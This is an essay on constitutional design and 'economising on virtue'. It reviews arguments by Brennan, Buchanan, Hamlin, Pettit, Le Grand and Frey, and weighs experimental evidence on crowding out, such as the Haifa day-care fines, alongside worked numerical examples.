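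How well elections keep selfish people out of office depends on who stands. Suppose two candidates are drawn at random from a pool in which 65 per cent are selfish, and that when only one of them is selfish, voters pick the unselfish one four times in five. The chance of a selfish winner falls from 65 per cent to about 51 per cent. If 95 per cent of the pool is selfish, the chance falls only to about 92 per cent, because voters seldom have a decent candidate to choose. Voters also have to recognise a decent candidate, which Hobbes thought people could not do.

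It is also unclear whether bad people want office most. Brennan and Buchanan reason that someone who wants roughly what everybody else wants has little need to hold power himself, since others would use it in much the same way, while someone who wants something unusual has more to gain. But this assumes that those in power already do what most people want. If they are corrupt, a citizen with ordinary wishes has a strong reason to replace them.

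An unusual aim is not necessarily a bad one. William Wilberforce spent about twenty years in the British Parliament trying to end the slave trade, against the wishes of many around him. Brennan and Buchanan allow that the projects of people who seek power may be "moral or otherwise", but they still expect those projects to conflict with what ordinary citizens want. That is a reason to be careful about giving officials discretion, because a zealot with a bad cause may want power as strongly as Wilberforce did. It is a weak reason to model officials as homo economicus, since a zealot, like a malicious official, may not respond to fines.

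### Honesty and public employment

Brennan and Buchanan offer the auction argument as reasoned speculation and cite no evidence about officeholders. Economists have since tested part of it by measuring the honesty of people who want government jobs, and the results differ between countries.

In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked Indian university students to roll a die 42 times in private and paid them more for higher reported scores. Nobody could catch an individual lying, but very high totals were unlikely without cheating. Students with high totals were more likely to want a government job. Hanna and Wang also found that the same test predicted corrupt behaviour among government employees.

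*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), by Sebastian Barfort and colleagues, reports the opposite in Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world. Students who cheated in a dice game were less likely to want to work in the public sector. They cared more about money and preferred better-paid private jobs. This contradicts the idea that public positions in general attract the worst people. A likely explanation for the difference is that dishonest people have more to gain from a government job in countries where officials can easily take bribes, though a comparison of two countries cannot establish this.

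Higher pay might therefore attract the wrong people in some places, as Barfort and colleagues concluded it would in Denmark. But in *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi studied a Mexican recruitment drive that randomly assigned each place an advertised monthly wage of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos. Applicants were more able where the wage was higher, and no less motivated by public service. This counts against the common fear that good pay drives away public-spirited people, but it doesn't contradict the Danish result, because the study did not test honesty directly.

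All three studies deal with ordinary government jobs, most of which carry far less discretion than a minister's. Brennan and Buchanan's argument should apply most strongly to the most powerful offices, where a dishonest holder has the most to gain, although voters and journalists also scrutinise those candidates most closely. The Indian and Danish results suggest that a constitutional designer should not use one value of k for every office. She needs to ask what a dishonest person could gain from each post, and a rule that reduces those gains may attract more honest applicants as well as improve conduct in office.

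## What it means to economise on virtue

One way to economise on virtue is to design posts that offer little to steal. An ordinarily decent person can safely hold such a post because she will rarely face a large temptation. Brennan and Hamlin trace the idea back at least to St Augustine, who regarded private property as a guard against sin. The phrase is much newer, and it is ambiguous, because economising on something can mean using less of it or wasting less of it.

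### Love as a scarce resource

The first version of the phrase comes from the British economist Dennis Robertson's 1954 lecture at Columbia University, "What Does the Economist Economize?" Robertson thought everyone feels a tension between self-interest and public duty. In his view, preachers have to persuade people to put duty first, and economists can make that task manageable by giving a "warning bark" at policies that increase the tension unnecessarily. He concluded that economists economise love. Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2020) reproduces the passage in which he explains that economising means "the full and thrifty utilization" of love, which implies that leaving goodwill idle is as wasteful as squandering it.

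Buchanan repeated the remark in a 1977 essay but changed its meaning. In the passage reproduced by DBx (2018) in *Quotation of the Day*, Buchanan says Robertson wanted economists to show how to "minimize the use" of love, and to bark at any proposal that needed love to work. Unpaid blood donation shows the difference. It depends on love, so Buchanan's economist would bark at it. Robertson's economist could wag his tail, Robertson's image for approval, because giving blood takes a donor only about an hour, which leaves little conflict between duty and interest, and because the system uses goodwill that might otherwise go unused.

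The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (1984) argued in *The Storrs Lectures* that defenders of the 1787 constitution thought public spirit was scarce and therefore proposed a constitution that "tries to economize on virtue". It requires public spirit from the mass of citizens only at rare moments of constitutional change, and leaves factions to pursue their own interests the rest of the time. The separation of powers gives presidents and legislators a reason to dispute one another's claims to speak for the people. Judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws, gives judges "special incentives" to uphold what citizens achieved at those rare moments.

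Ackerman's usage is closer to Robertson's than to Buchanan's. He says the aim is to "make the most of what virtue we have", and he quotes Hamilton's remark in *The Federalist 76* that assuming everyone is venal is almost as great an error as assuming everyone is upright. He rejects the political scientist Robert Dahl's reading of the *Federalist* essays as a failed attempt to design a republic that needs no virtue. He thinks citizens are short of time as well as public spirit. A state could compel every adult to discuss politics for an hour or two a day, but he thinks the result would be a disaster.

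### Virtue as a motive and as a disposition

Brennan and Hamlin discussed different meanings of "virtue" and "economising" in their 1995 paper, and returned to them in *Democratic Devices and Desires*. In the book, people have a desire to act morally alongside their other desires. This desire may affect each decision directly, or it may lead a person to adopt a moral disposition, such as always keeping promises.

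Suppose two officials are each offered a bribe. One weighs her wish to act rightly against the money, so she refuses £5,000 but might accept £50,000. The other long ago became someone who does not take bribes, and he does not consider the amount. A rule that keeps bribes small makes the first official honest but has no effect on the second. Safeguards therefore do most for people whose virtue is real but limited, and a designer who assumes that everyone is a knave overlooks them.

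Brennan and Hamlin (2000), in *Mechanisms and dispositional choice*, separate economising on virtue "in use" from economising on it "in allocation". Economising in use means relying on less virtue. A speed camera does this because drivers slow down whether or not they care about pedestrians. Economising in allocation means getting more out of the virtue that already exists, as when a hospital puts its most conscientious nurse on the ward where nobody can check her work.

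### When safeguards produce virtue and when they destroy it

Brennan and Hamlin model whether such institutions erode virtue. In their model, people choose their dispositions: a person can set out to become trustworthy, much as he can set out to become fit. Each person chooses knowing that an imperfect screening device affects who gets a position and an imperfect sanctioning device punishes misconduct. Brennan and Hamlin then look for the conditions under which these institutions produce virtue and those under which they destroy it.

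A simplified, invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a town licenses as a notary anyone who passes a character check. Trustworthy people pass 60 per cent of the time and opportunists 20 per cent. A licence is worth 100 to anyone, and an opportunist who gets one makes another 80 by fraud. Being trustworthy also means giving up dishonest gains in the rest of life, and the amount given up is spread evenly between 0 and 100 across the population.

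On average, a trustworthy person earns 60 (0.6 × 100) from notary work and an opportunistic person earns 36 (0.2 × 180). Becoming trustworthy is therefore worthwhile for anyone whose cost of doing so is below 24, which is 24 per cent of people. The town then starts fining notaries 100 for fraud. It catches half of the fraudulent ones but also fines some honest ones by mistake.

| Fine | Opportunists who pass the check | Honest notaries fined by mistake | People who choose to be trustworthy |
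|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – | 24% |
| 100 | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| 100 | 30% | 10% | 15% |

The fine produces virtue if it is accurate enough and destroys it if it is not. Let a and b be the shares of trustworthy people and opportunists who pass the check, and s and e the shares of fraudulent and honest notaries who are fined. As long as fraud still pays, a higher fine increases the number of trustworthy people only if

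s/e > a/b.

Here a/b is 3, so fraudulent notaries must be fined more than three times as often as honest ones. A better character check makes this condition harder to meet, because trustworthy people are then more likely to hold licences and so to be fined by mistake. The check still matters more than the fine. When the check lets through 30 per cent of opportunists instead of 20, the trustworthy share falls to 15 per cent even though the fine is fairly accurate.

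So there is no general answer to the charge that institutions that economise on virtue erode it. The example also leaves out the possibility that penalties directly weaken people's sense of duty, which economists have studied in experiments on crowding out.

### Paying a judge

Economising on virtue can mean three policies: needing less virtue, saving it for tasks where incentives fail, and picking people who have it. Judging is a hard case for all three because it is difficult to pay a judge by results. The result that matters is a correct decision, and anyone who could easily check that would hardly need a judge. Paying her for each case would reward haste, and paying her according to how often appeal courts uphold her would reward guessing what senior judges think.

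A court can rely less on a judge's virtue if it pays her a fixed salary and bars her from cases in which she has a financial interest. Suppose ruling for one side would earn her $10,000. She will decide honestly only if justice is worth more than that to her. If the rules remove the $10,000, the slightest preference for justice is enough. But a knave has no such preference, so once he has nothing to gain from either verdict, he has no reason to read the papers and could decide at random. The 1985 argument gives designers a good reason to remove a judge's stake in the outcome, but removing it doesn't give the judge a reason to get the answer right.

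The second policy is to put conscientious judges where nobody can check their work. Suppose a country has 100 judges, of whom 30 are conscientious. In 80 posts, appeals catch most mistakes, and a careless judge does 5 units of harm. In the other 20, which might handle child custody cases that depend on whom the judge believes, a careless judge does 50.

| How the country fills the 20 hard-to-check posts | Careless judges in them | Careless judges elsewhere | Total harm |
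|---|---|---|---|
| At random, on average | 14 | 56 | 980 |
| With conscientious judges | 0 | 70 | 350 |

Harm falls by almost two-thirds without any judge becoming more virtuous. This is close to what Robertson meant by thrift, but someone first has to know which judges are conscientious.

Brennan's own answer to that problem is to let people sort themselves. Coates (1998), reviewing the essay collection *The Theory of Institutional Design*, summarises Brennan's chapter "Selection and the Currency of Reward". Brennan treats virtue as a resource that some people have more of than others, and argues that those with the most should go where it does the most good. An employer can encourage this through the kind of reward it offers. A university that offers time for research rather than a high salary will attract people who love scholarship.

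Suppose that any lawyer suited to be a judge can earn 200 in private practice. Deciding cases well is worth 80 to a conscientious lawyer and 10 to an indifferent one. At a judicial salary of 150, the post is worth 230 to the conscientious lawyer, who applies, and 160 to the indifferent one, who does not. Any salary between 120 and 190 has this effect, without anyone having to assess the lawyers' motives.

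Low pay stops working as a screen if the office is lucrative in other ways. If a dishonest judge could collect 60 in bribes, the post would be worth 220 to an indifferent lawyer willing to take them, and he would apply too. So a court must make dishonesty unprofitable before low pay can help it select good people. But the safeguards can also put good people off. If detailed supervision halves the value of the work to the conscientious lawyer, the post is worth only 190 to her at the same salary, and she stays in practice. The court can still attract her by paying more than 160, though this narrows the range of salaries that separate the two lawyers. Low pay may also exclude conscientious people who have debts or families to support. In the Mexican recruitment drive, higher wages attracted abler applicants who were no less motivated by public service, which is a reason to be wary of relying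 on low pay.

### Choosing good rulers and keeping them good

In *The Federalist 57*, a defence of the proposed House of Representatives, Madison wrote that a constitution should find virtuous rulers and keep them virtuous. He relied on elections to find them and, above all, on short terms to keep them virtuous. Brennan and Buchanan treated the selection of rulers mainly as a danger, since they expected office to attract people who would misuse it.

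Brennan and Hamlin's *Introduction* (2000) proposes a "more moralised conception" of what people want than public choice theorists normally use. If people differ in virtue, a rule can improve government by changing who holds office, even if it changes nobody's conduct. This is compatible with behavioural symmetry, as long as the analyst starts by assuming the same mixture of people in markets and politics.

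Brennan and Hamlin expect elections to promote the virtuous, because voters give up very little by making moral choices. Roger Congleton, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, illustrates this with a shopper who gives up a running shoe she wanted because it came from a sweatshop. A voter who backs an honest candidate against his own interest, by contrast, gives up almost nothing, since his vote is very unlikely to decide the result. If that candidate's policies would cost him $1,000 and his vote has a one in a million chance of being decisive, voting for her costs him a tenth of a cent on average. Voters are therefore freer to choose on moral grounds, and Brennan and Hamlin infer that winners will on average be more virtuous than the people who elect them.

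Several of their recommendations would look reckless by the standards of the 1985 book. To attract the right sort of person, citizens might safely give elected representatives more discretion and less pay than comparable people in business have. A constitution might also establish an unelected supreme court, with members chosen for their constitutional virtue, to police the legislature.

Congleton finds most of this reasonable but doubts that the most virtuous politicians rise to the top. He points to Lyndon Johnson, Richard Nixon and Bill Clinton, whose supporters stayed with them after their devious methods became known. He regards both candidates in the 1980 presidential election as people of high character, but Jimmy Carter, generally seen as the more strictly moral, lost to Ronald Reagan, who promised a better economy. A few presidents cannot settle the matter, but the argument that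 virtuous politicians rise also has a gap. If people give up almost nothing by voting as they please, they can vote out of spite or party loyalty as easily as for virtue. Congleton adds that markets may be better at rewarding decency, because a customer can leave a dishonest butcher at once, while a voter must accept a candidate's character and policies together.

Brennan and Hamlin argue that people follow moral norms partly because others prefer to deal with those who do. An official may therefore lose the habit once he has power and no longer needs anyone's good opinion, so they do not simply trust the people whom elections select. They keep the familiar safeguards, including two legislative chambers, federalism and regular elections. Their book abandons the single model of selfish behaviour used in 1985, but the constitutional designer must still limit what officials can get away with,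 and must now do so without driving away people who would have behaved well.

### Sanctions that start gently

The political philosopher Philip Pettit would rely much more on people's existing goodwill. In *Liberalism and Republicanism*, Pettit (1993) describes a republican tradition in which liberty is secure only if citizens and officials have civic virtue, "whether spontaneously or under well designed institutional pressures". In *Institutional Design and Rational Choice*, Pettit (1996) then asks which pressures a sympathetic reading of economists' theory of choice would support. Coates reports that rational people, as Pettit describes them, want social acceptance as well as money, and often do the right thing without weighing costs and benefits. A harsh new penalty for slacking may lead them to start weighing those costs and benefits.

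Pettit calls rules written for knaves "deviant-centred" and prefers "complier-centred" ones, which start with people already willing to comply. Tena-Sánchez (2011), in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design wich Promote Compliance*, sets out the order in which Pettit would use screening and sanctions. Designers should first screen people and options, for instance by letting the parties to a case reject a juror who has an interest in it. Screening can also add options, such as a way for people to complain. Designers should then use mild sanctions that do not treat anyone as a villain and, if possible, express trust. Only people who keep offending should face penalties strong enough to control a knave.

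For this last step Pettit borrows the "enforcement pyramid" of Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who study regulation. A regulator first tries to persuade a company, and moves to a harsher measure only when the milder ones have failed. The harshest is a drastic measure such as taking away the company's licence. So Pettit would still penalise knaves, but only after milder measures have failed. Braithwaite (2018) still gives deterrence a role, despite thin evidence that it reduces crime, partly because it can push people towards methods that work better.

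According to Coates, Pettit thinks the mere possibility that deviant-centred rules will increase misconduct is enough to reject them. Like maximin, this reasoning ignores probabilities. Gentle rules might also increase misconduct, if knaves learn that a first offence goes unpunished, so the same reasoning would rule out Pettit's own proposal.

Escalation has the advantage of not requiring anyone to observe character. Everyone first faces the mildest response, and what they do next reveals something about them. Suppose an agency catches one offence in four. If it dismisses officials the first time it catches them, a persistent knave commits four offences on average before he is dismissed. If it waits until the third time, he commits twelve. But suppose an honest official also has a 5 per cent chance each year of being wrongly found guilty. Over ten years, dismissal at the first finding would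 remove about 40 per cent of honest officials, while dismissal at the third would remove only about 1 per cent.

So patience allows each knave eight extra offences but saves many honest careers. That is a good trade-off if the offence is a late report or a padded expense claim, but a terrible one if a single offence can ruin somebody's life, as when a judge sells a verdict in a murder trial. Escalation also fails against a knave who behaves perfectly until there is something worth stealing. For posts like these, Pettit would have to rely on screening, which brings back the problem of telling who is trustworthy.

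### Schemes for knights and knaves

Julian Le Grand, a British social policy scholar, starts from the premise that nobody knows what motivates people in public services. In *Knights, Knaves or Pawns?* (1997), he argues that the founders of Britain's post-war welfare state expected public-spirited "knights" to pay for it and run it for the benefit of passive "pawns". By the 1990s, policymakers had come to see everyone involved as self-interested "knaves". Neither view rested on much evidence. *Should Citizens of a Welfare State Be Transformed into “Queens”?* (2005), a review of his later book, explains that he came to treat motive and power to act as separate scales, with "queens" at the opposite end of the power scale from pawns.

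Le Grand gives a fair account of the case for assuming knavery when motives are unknown. Imagine a hospital in which most doctors work hard for their patients, while a few spend their time playing golf. Performance-related pay would give those few a reason to work, supposedly without changing how the others behave. But a devoted doctor whose pay suddenly rises may wonder whether she had been accepting too little, and start to think about her own advantage. Le Grand adds that this would matter less if the measure of performance had no loopholes, which is seldom the case.

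The more the measure misses of what patients need, the fewer knights can start working to it before performance pay does more harm than good. Suppose the hospital has 90 knights who each do 100 units of good and 10 knaves who each do 20. Performance pay raises each knave to only 70, because the measure is incomplete. If the knights do not change, the hospital gains 500 units. But each knight who starts working to the measure also falls to 70, a loss of 30, so the hospital ends up worse off if 17 or more do so.

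Le Grand therefore looks for "robust" policies, which work whatever people's motives are. One example is a pair of British schemes for improving family doctors' surgeries. The state paid doctors who bought new premises roughly the interest on a mortgage for the full price, and it paid up to two-thirds of the cost of improvements. The schemes appealed to the knight because patients got a better surgery, and to the knave because the doctor owned a more valuable building. He cites a survey that put annual spending under these schemes at £6,500 per doctor, compared with £620 on maintaining and refurbishing doctors' suites in health centres. That shows the schemes were popular, but such a generous subsidy might have attracted doctors of any kind, and the figures do not measure patients' health or value for taxpayers.

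Le Grand also proposes that the state pay for a basic level of long-term care and match, pound for pound and up to a limit, whatever people or their relatives add. Under the British means test, families gained by hiding their savings, whereas matching would reward them for contributing, whether from affection or self-interest. He admits that matching would give more to those who could afford to contribute more.

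When character can't be observed, a robust scheme has one clear advantage over Brennan and Hamlin's selection and Pettit's escalation, because it does not have to sort people either before they take a post or after they misbehave. But it depends on finding an action that serves both the public and the person taking it, and some jobs offer few. Requiring a judge to publish signed reasons comes close, since a knight wants to explain herself to the losing side and a knave wants a reputation that will bring promotion. This works only as far as readers can tell good reasoning from bad. In a custody case that turned on which parent seemed truthful, the judge can write a persuasive opinion for either side, and the court can do little more than offer the job on terms that a conscientious lawyer would accept and a careless one would refuse.

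## Whether rules made for selfish people make people selfish

Le Grand worried that performance pay might teach a devoted doctor to think about her own advantage. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey had the same worry about whole constitutions. In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), he argued that laws written for knaves can weaken everyone else's public spirit. If they weaken it enough, people will behave worse under a strict rule than under a lenient one, even though the strict rule's penalties deter some of them.

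Economists call it crowding out when rewards, penalties or signs of distrust weaken moral or intrinsic motives. Brennan and Buchanan thought that public-spirited motives were delicate, and that institutions could protect them by not depending on them. Frey replies that institutions designed this way may themselves weaken those motives.

### Frey's argument

Frey and colleagues describe two ways a rule can weaken a good motive. Someone who has to do something no longer feels she is choosing it, so she stops supplying her own reason. She may also conclude that nobody has noticed her goodwill, and come to value it less herself. They give the example of dinner at a friend's house, where no guest offers to pay because the offer would spoil the friendship that led to the invitation. They add that the damage may spread, so that a taxpayer who resents being treated as a cheat might also give less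 to charity.

They do not expect this to happen every time. They think people lose motivation when they see a rule as controlling and gain it when they see the rule as supportive. Economists call the gain "crowding in". For constitutions, they think two conditions matter most. People who took part in making a decision are less likely to resent it, and close contact between the enforcer and the person obeying makes resentment worse. Frey therefore keeps penalties, and wants a constitution that is strict enough to deter people from exploiting it but still conveys trust in citizens and politicians.

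### The assumption that motives add up

Economists who expect a fine to work usually assume that it won't affect people's sense of duty. The American economist Bowles calls this the separability assumption in *Machiavelli's Mistake*, a 2014 draft of his book *The Moral Economy*. He objects that economists after Hume and Adam Smith added incentives to moral motives as if neither could affect the other. He does not accuse Hume or Smith themselves of thinking that everyone is selfish, since they plainly did not.

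Bowles writes the total effect of an incentive as its direct effect plus its indirect effect on people's values. A simple invented version for a fine of £f is

change in compliance = (a − b)f − c.

Here a is the number of percentage points each pound of the fine adds to compliance by deterrence, and b is the number it removes by weakening motivation. The last term, c, is the loss from having any fine, however small.

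Suppose that 60 per cent of people comply without a fine, and that a is 0.5, b is 0.1 and c is 10. A £10 fine changes compliance by (0.5 − 0.1) × 10 − 10, or −6 points, so 54 per cent comply. A £50 fine changes it by (0.5 − 0.1) × 50 − 10, or +10 points, so 70 per cent comply. A £25 fine leaves compliance unchanged, so a designer should set a higher fine or none at all.

The £50 fine raises compliance, but it also crowds out virtue. If people's sense of duty had stayed the same, compliance would have risen to 85 per cent, 15 points higher than it did. An official who compared compliance before and after the fine would count it as a success and miss this loss.

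Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, state a more general condition. A person chooses the amount of effort, P, that maximises its benefits B less its costs C, and both may depend on the strength of outside intervention, E. More intervention raises effort only if

B_PE − C_PE > 0,

where B_PE is the change in the benefit of a little more effort and C_PE the change in its cost. Deterrence lowers the cost of obeying relative to disobeying, so C_PE is negative. Crowding out lowers the satisfaction of obeying, so B_PE is negative too. If intervention cuts the cost by 5 and the satisfaction by 3, people try harder, but if it cuts the satisfaction by 7, they try less.

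Bowles applies this reasoning to an experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala, who asked 192 German students to contribute to a common project. In two versions of the game, the largest contributor received a bonus.

| Bonus | What a selfish student would give | What students would give if motives added up | What they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 37 | 37 |
| Low | 30 | 42 | 38 |
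| High | 50 | 62 | 53 |

The high bonus raised contributions from 37 to 53, but the part that self-interest cannot explain fell from 12 units to 3, so by the end the students were giving little more than purely self-interested people would. Bowles estimates that the mere presence of a bonus removed 21 per cent of their generosity, and that each further unit of bonus then added 26 per cent less than it should have. He fitted a straight line to only two sizes of bonus, so the split between the two effects is rough, though the overall shortfall doesn't depend on it.

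### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which closed at four in the afternoon. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay behind. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late pick-ups for four weeks and then had six randomly chosen centres announce a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for a delay of ten minutes or more. The centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later. These are the averages for each centre from the study's weekly records.

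| Late pick-ups per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Bowles thinks the parents had felt an obligation not to keep the teachers waiting, and that the fine led them to treat lateness as something they could buy. The price was reasonable compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter in Israel charged. But even in the last four weeks, parents collected about nine children in ten on time.

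Gneezy and Rustichini prefer an explanation in which nobody's morals change. The contract with the parents did not mention lateness, so parents might have feared that the centre would exclude their child if they came late too often. Once the fine was introduced, they could infer that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. The weekly figures fit this account well. Late pick-ups averaged 6.5 per centre in the first week of the fine, slightly fewer than before, then rose to about 11, 14 and 17 over the next three weeks, as if parents were testing how the centres would react. On this account, parents still knew after the fine was removed that the centres were unlikely to do anything worse.

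A completely selfish parent would have behaved the same way. The most famous case of crowding out may therefore involve no loss of virtue, although both explanations could be true at once and the records are not enough to separate them. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a very large fine would probably have ended lateness.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, described the day-care situation to people recruited online and asked what they would do. Fines reduced the lateness people expected of themselves, and did not change their moral concerns about it in the way crowding out requires. This is only moderate evidence against the original result, because survey respondents don't have to face a teacher when they arrive late and can't learn over several weeks that nothing worse than a fine will happen.

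### Paying residents to accept nuclear waste

In 1993 Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of a part of central Switzerland that the authorities were considering for a nuclear waste store. About half said they would accept it. When the interviewers added an offer of yearly compensation worth thousands of dollars per person, only about a quarter did. Frey argues that many residents had seen accepting the store as a civic duty, but saw it as a bad bargain once they were offered money.

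These were survey answers, so nobody had to live beside the waste or turn down actual money. Compensation might also make a site seem more dangerous, though Frey and Oberholzer-Gee checked for this and found little sign of it. Some residents may have seen the offer as a bribe. Bowles describes a similar reaction among Jewish settlers and Palestinians who were asked about political compromises. Those who regarded their side's claims as sacred were angrier about a compromise if it came with money for their own group.

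The Swiss survey supports Frey's claim that money can weaken a sense of duty. It is weaker support for his claim about laws that treat people as knaves, since an offer of compensation does not treat anyone that way.

### Contracts that courts enforce half the time

Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2000), in *More Order with Less Law*, found another way enforcement might make people less honest. In their game, the first player decides whether to offer a contract and the second decides whether to honour it. Without a contract, each gets 50 cents. If the second player honours the contract, each gets 150. If he breaks it and the court doesn't hold him liable, he gets 250 and the first player gets 20. If the court does hold him liable, he gets 120 and the first player still gets 150.

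The chance that the court will act affects both players, as a calculation from these payoffs shows.

| Chance of enforcement | Average gain from breaking the contract | First player's average gain from dealing with a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 237 | 33 |
| 50% | 185 | 85 |
| 90% | 133 | 137 |

When the chance of enforcement is 90 per cent, cheating yields less than the 150 an honest player gets, so even selfish players are honest. At 10 per cent, cheating earns more than honesty, but dealing with a cheat is worse for the first player than having no contract, so she looks carefully for an honest partner. At 50 per cent, cheating still earns more, and the first player gains 85 even from a known cheat, so she has no reason to be careful. Bohnet and colleagues assume that whichever behaviour earns more will spread. Honesty then grows under weak enforcement, because honest people get the contracts,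 and dies out under middling enforcement, which with these payoffs means a chance of about 23 to 77 per cent.

They tested the model on 154 students in six sessions. The students played three rounds at one of the three levels of enforcement and then six rounds at 10 per cent. In the five sessions in which partners changed at random, second players honoured 41 per cent of contracts in the first of those six rounds and 77 per cent in the last. Second players were more likely to be honest the longer their group had played under weak enforcement, and less likely if it had started with middling enforcement. Thirty-three of the 69 second players switched from cheating to honesty, and only four changed in a way the model did not predict.

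Weak enforcement still left many contracts unmade or broken. In the last round, first players refused to offer 35 of the 69 possible contracts, and the students made and honoured only 38 per cent of the 69. Strong enforcement gave the best results at once, and the differences between groups with different histories faded with time. The experiment also left out the mechanism that is supposed to reward honesty. First players knew how many contracts second players had honoured in the previous round, but not whether their own partner was honest, so an honest player could not attract more contracts than a cheat. The model therefore doesn't explain why the students became more honest.

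Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the law on corruption may fall in the dangerous range. American law allows a fine of up to three times the bribe, but the chance of catching an official is probably well below one in three, so the expected fine is smaller than the bribe. The threat of prison adds to the deterrent. But the comparison with contracts fails in an important way. Weak enforcement might make citizens choose politicians more carefully, but they cannot refuse to have a government.

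### Paying people for what they enjoy

Much of the wider case for crowding out rests on psychology experiments in which researchers pay people to do something enjoyable, such as solving puzzles, and then stop paying. If these people then do less of it than others who were never paid, the researchers conclude that payment reduced their interest. Frey and Jegen recount an early dispute over this work. Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled many of the experiments in 1994, and a later article using the same data called the harmful effect largely a myth. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 97 results and found a reliable, moderately large effect. They complained that the sceptics had dropped almost a fifth of the relevant studies and had included dull tasks that nobody wanted to do.

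Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022), in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, reviewed more than 100 of these tests and found weaknesses in the evidence on both sides. Madrian, in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, an interview with Esteves-Sorenson, reports that a typical test had only 15 participants. None of the tests reported all three of the time people spent, the amount they produced and their speed. Someone who solves ten puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 30 has spent less time, produced the same amount and worked faster, so a researcher could report harm, no effect or an improvement, depending on the measure.

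In an experiment by Esteves-Sorenson and Broce, volunteers tasted and rated cookies in two sessions without knowing that they were part of an academic study. Those told at the start of the first session that they would receive 75 cents a cookie rated 62 per cent more cookies than unpaid volunteers and worked 29 per cent faster. When the payment unexpectedly stopped in the second session, they still rated slightly more cookies than those who were never paid. Their ratings may have become sloppier, which the researchers tentatively attribute to disappointment about the money. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce conclude that a standard economic model fits the results better than crowding out does.

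This experiment is good evidence that payment does not generally spoil enjoyment, and Frey and colleagues had relied on the earlier psychological research to argue that crowding out is robust. But we can learn little from it about taxpayers who feel insulted, because tasting cookies is not a civic duty and paying people 75 cents a cookie does not imply that they are distrusted.

### Why similar fines can have opposite effects

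Bowles thinks that people draw conclusions from an incentive about whoever introduced it and about their situation. A worker may infer that her employer distrusts her, wants to control her or is greedy. A parent may infer that lateness is acceptable as long as he pays. But an incentive may also remind people that others depend on them, which can strengthen their sense of duty, so Bowles does not think that incentives are harmful in themselves.

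Two experiments in rural Colombia illustrate both possibilities. Juan Camilo Cardenas and colleagues asked villagers to decide, for real money, how much to take from an imaginary shared forest. Each villager earned more by taking more, whatever the others did, but the group earned the most if everyone held back. Without any rule, villagers took 44 per cent less than the amount that would have earned each of them the most. The experimenters then introduced a small fine for some groups, who at first took much less. Over eight rounds, though, they gradually increased their take until it was almost as much as selfish people facing the fine would have taken. Groups whose members could talk to one another, without any fine, took slightly less than before.

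In a later experiment of the same type, the fine increased restraint. Villagers facing the fine took 55 per cent less than purely selfish people would have taken under the same fine, compared with 44 per cent less when there was no fine. Raising the fine made almost no difference. Cardenas concluded that the fine had worked as a signal, by drawing attention to the need to conserve the forest.

Bowles wants lawmakers to look for incentives that support moral motives. He mentions market regulators who fine a company and also make it disclose what it did, so that the penalty comes with public shame. Bentham similarly said that punishments should be "moral lessons". But it is hard to know in advance how people will take a new rule. One researcher tried small fines on similar villagers in similar games and got opposite results, so Bowles's account is better at explaining an effect afterwards than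 at predicting it. Lawmakers who cannot predict a rule's effect should try it on a small scale first, where possible.

### Limits on officials

The behaviour of parents and residents is weak evidence about how ministers would behave. The Haifa centres changed an informal understanding in the middle of the year, and the parents dealt with the staff every day. A constitutional limit usually predates the career of the official who must obey it. It applies to everyone who holds the post, and she accepts it when she takes the job. By Frey's conditions, she should resent it less than a rule her superior invents for her. Many constitutional limits also have no price. A fine lets a parent buy an extra half-hour, but a minister cannot pay a fee to bypass a second chamber.

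There is less evidence about public servants, and most of it concerns ordinary conditions of employment. Bowles's first example is the Boston fire department. In December 2001 the commissioner suspected that firemen were calling in sick to get long weekends, so he replaced unlimited paid sick leave with 15 days a year. Ten times as many firemen called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before, and he responded by cancelling their holiday bonuses. The next year they took 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. This looks like crowding out, but it also looks like an industrial dispute, in which selfish workers have good reason to make a new rule expensive for their employer.

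Thomas Schelling, who worked in the White House in the early 1950s, gave Bowles another example. Staff there readily gave up their Saturdays for meetings until the president ordered overtime pay for Saturday work. The meetings then almost disappeared. Schelling thought the pay had changed how people felt about the work. A more mundane explanation is that Saturday meetings now cost money, so the people in charge stopped calling them.

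A much larger study followed 11,320 cadets from the US military academy at West Point. Among cadets who had mainly wanted to serve or to become officers, those who also had strong career motives were less likely to earn a commission, but cadets with little interest in the army for its own sake were more likely to earn one if they had career motives. These are correlations, and they concern motives the cadets already had when they arrived, but they suggest that an institution full of idealists should be careful about advertising pay and prospects.

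Even if a strict rule does create more knaves, it may still reduce the harm they do. Suppose it blocks a share r of the harm that each knave would do, and raises the share of knaves among officials from k to k′. Leaving aside the good that officials do, total harm rises only if

(1 − r)k′ > k.

A rule that blocks three-quarters of the harm each knave does backfires only if the number of knaves more than quadruples, say from 10 per cent of officials to over 40 per cent. If more than a quarter of officials are knaves to begin with, it cannot backfire in this way. A rule that blocks only a tenth of the harm backfires if the share rises from 10 to just over 11 per cent. Crowding out is therefore a much better argument against petty, ineffective controls than against limits that take away a dangerous power.

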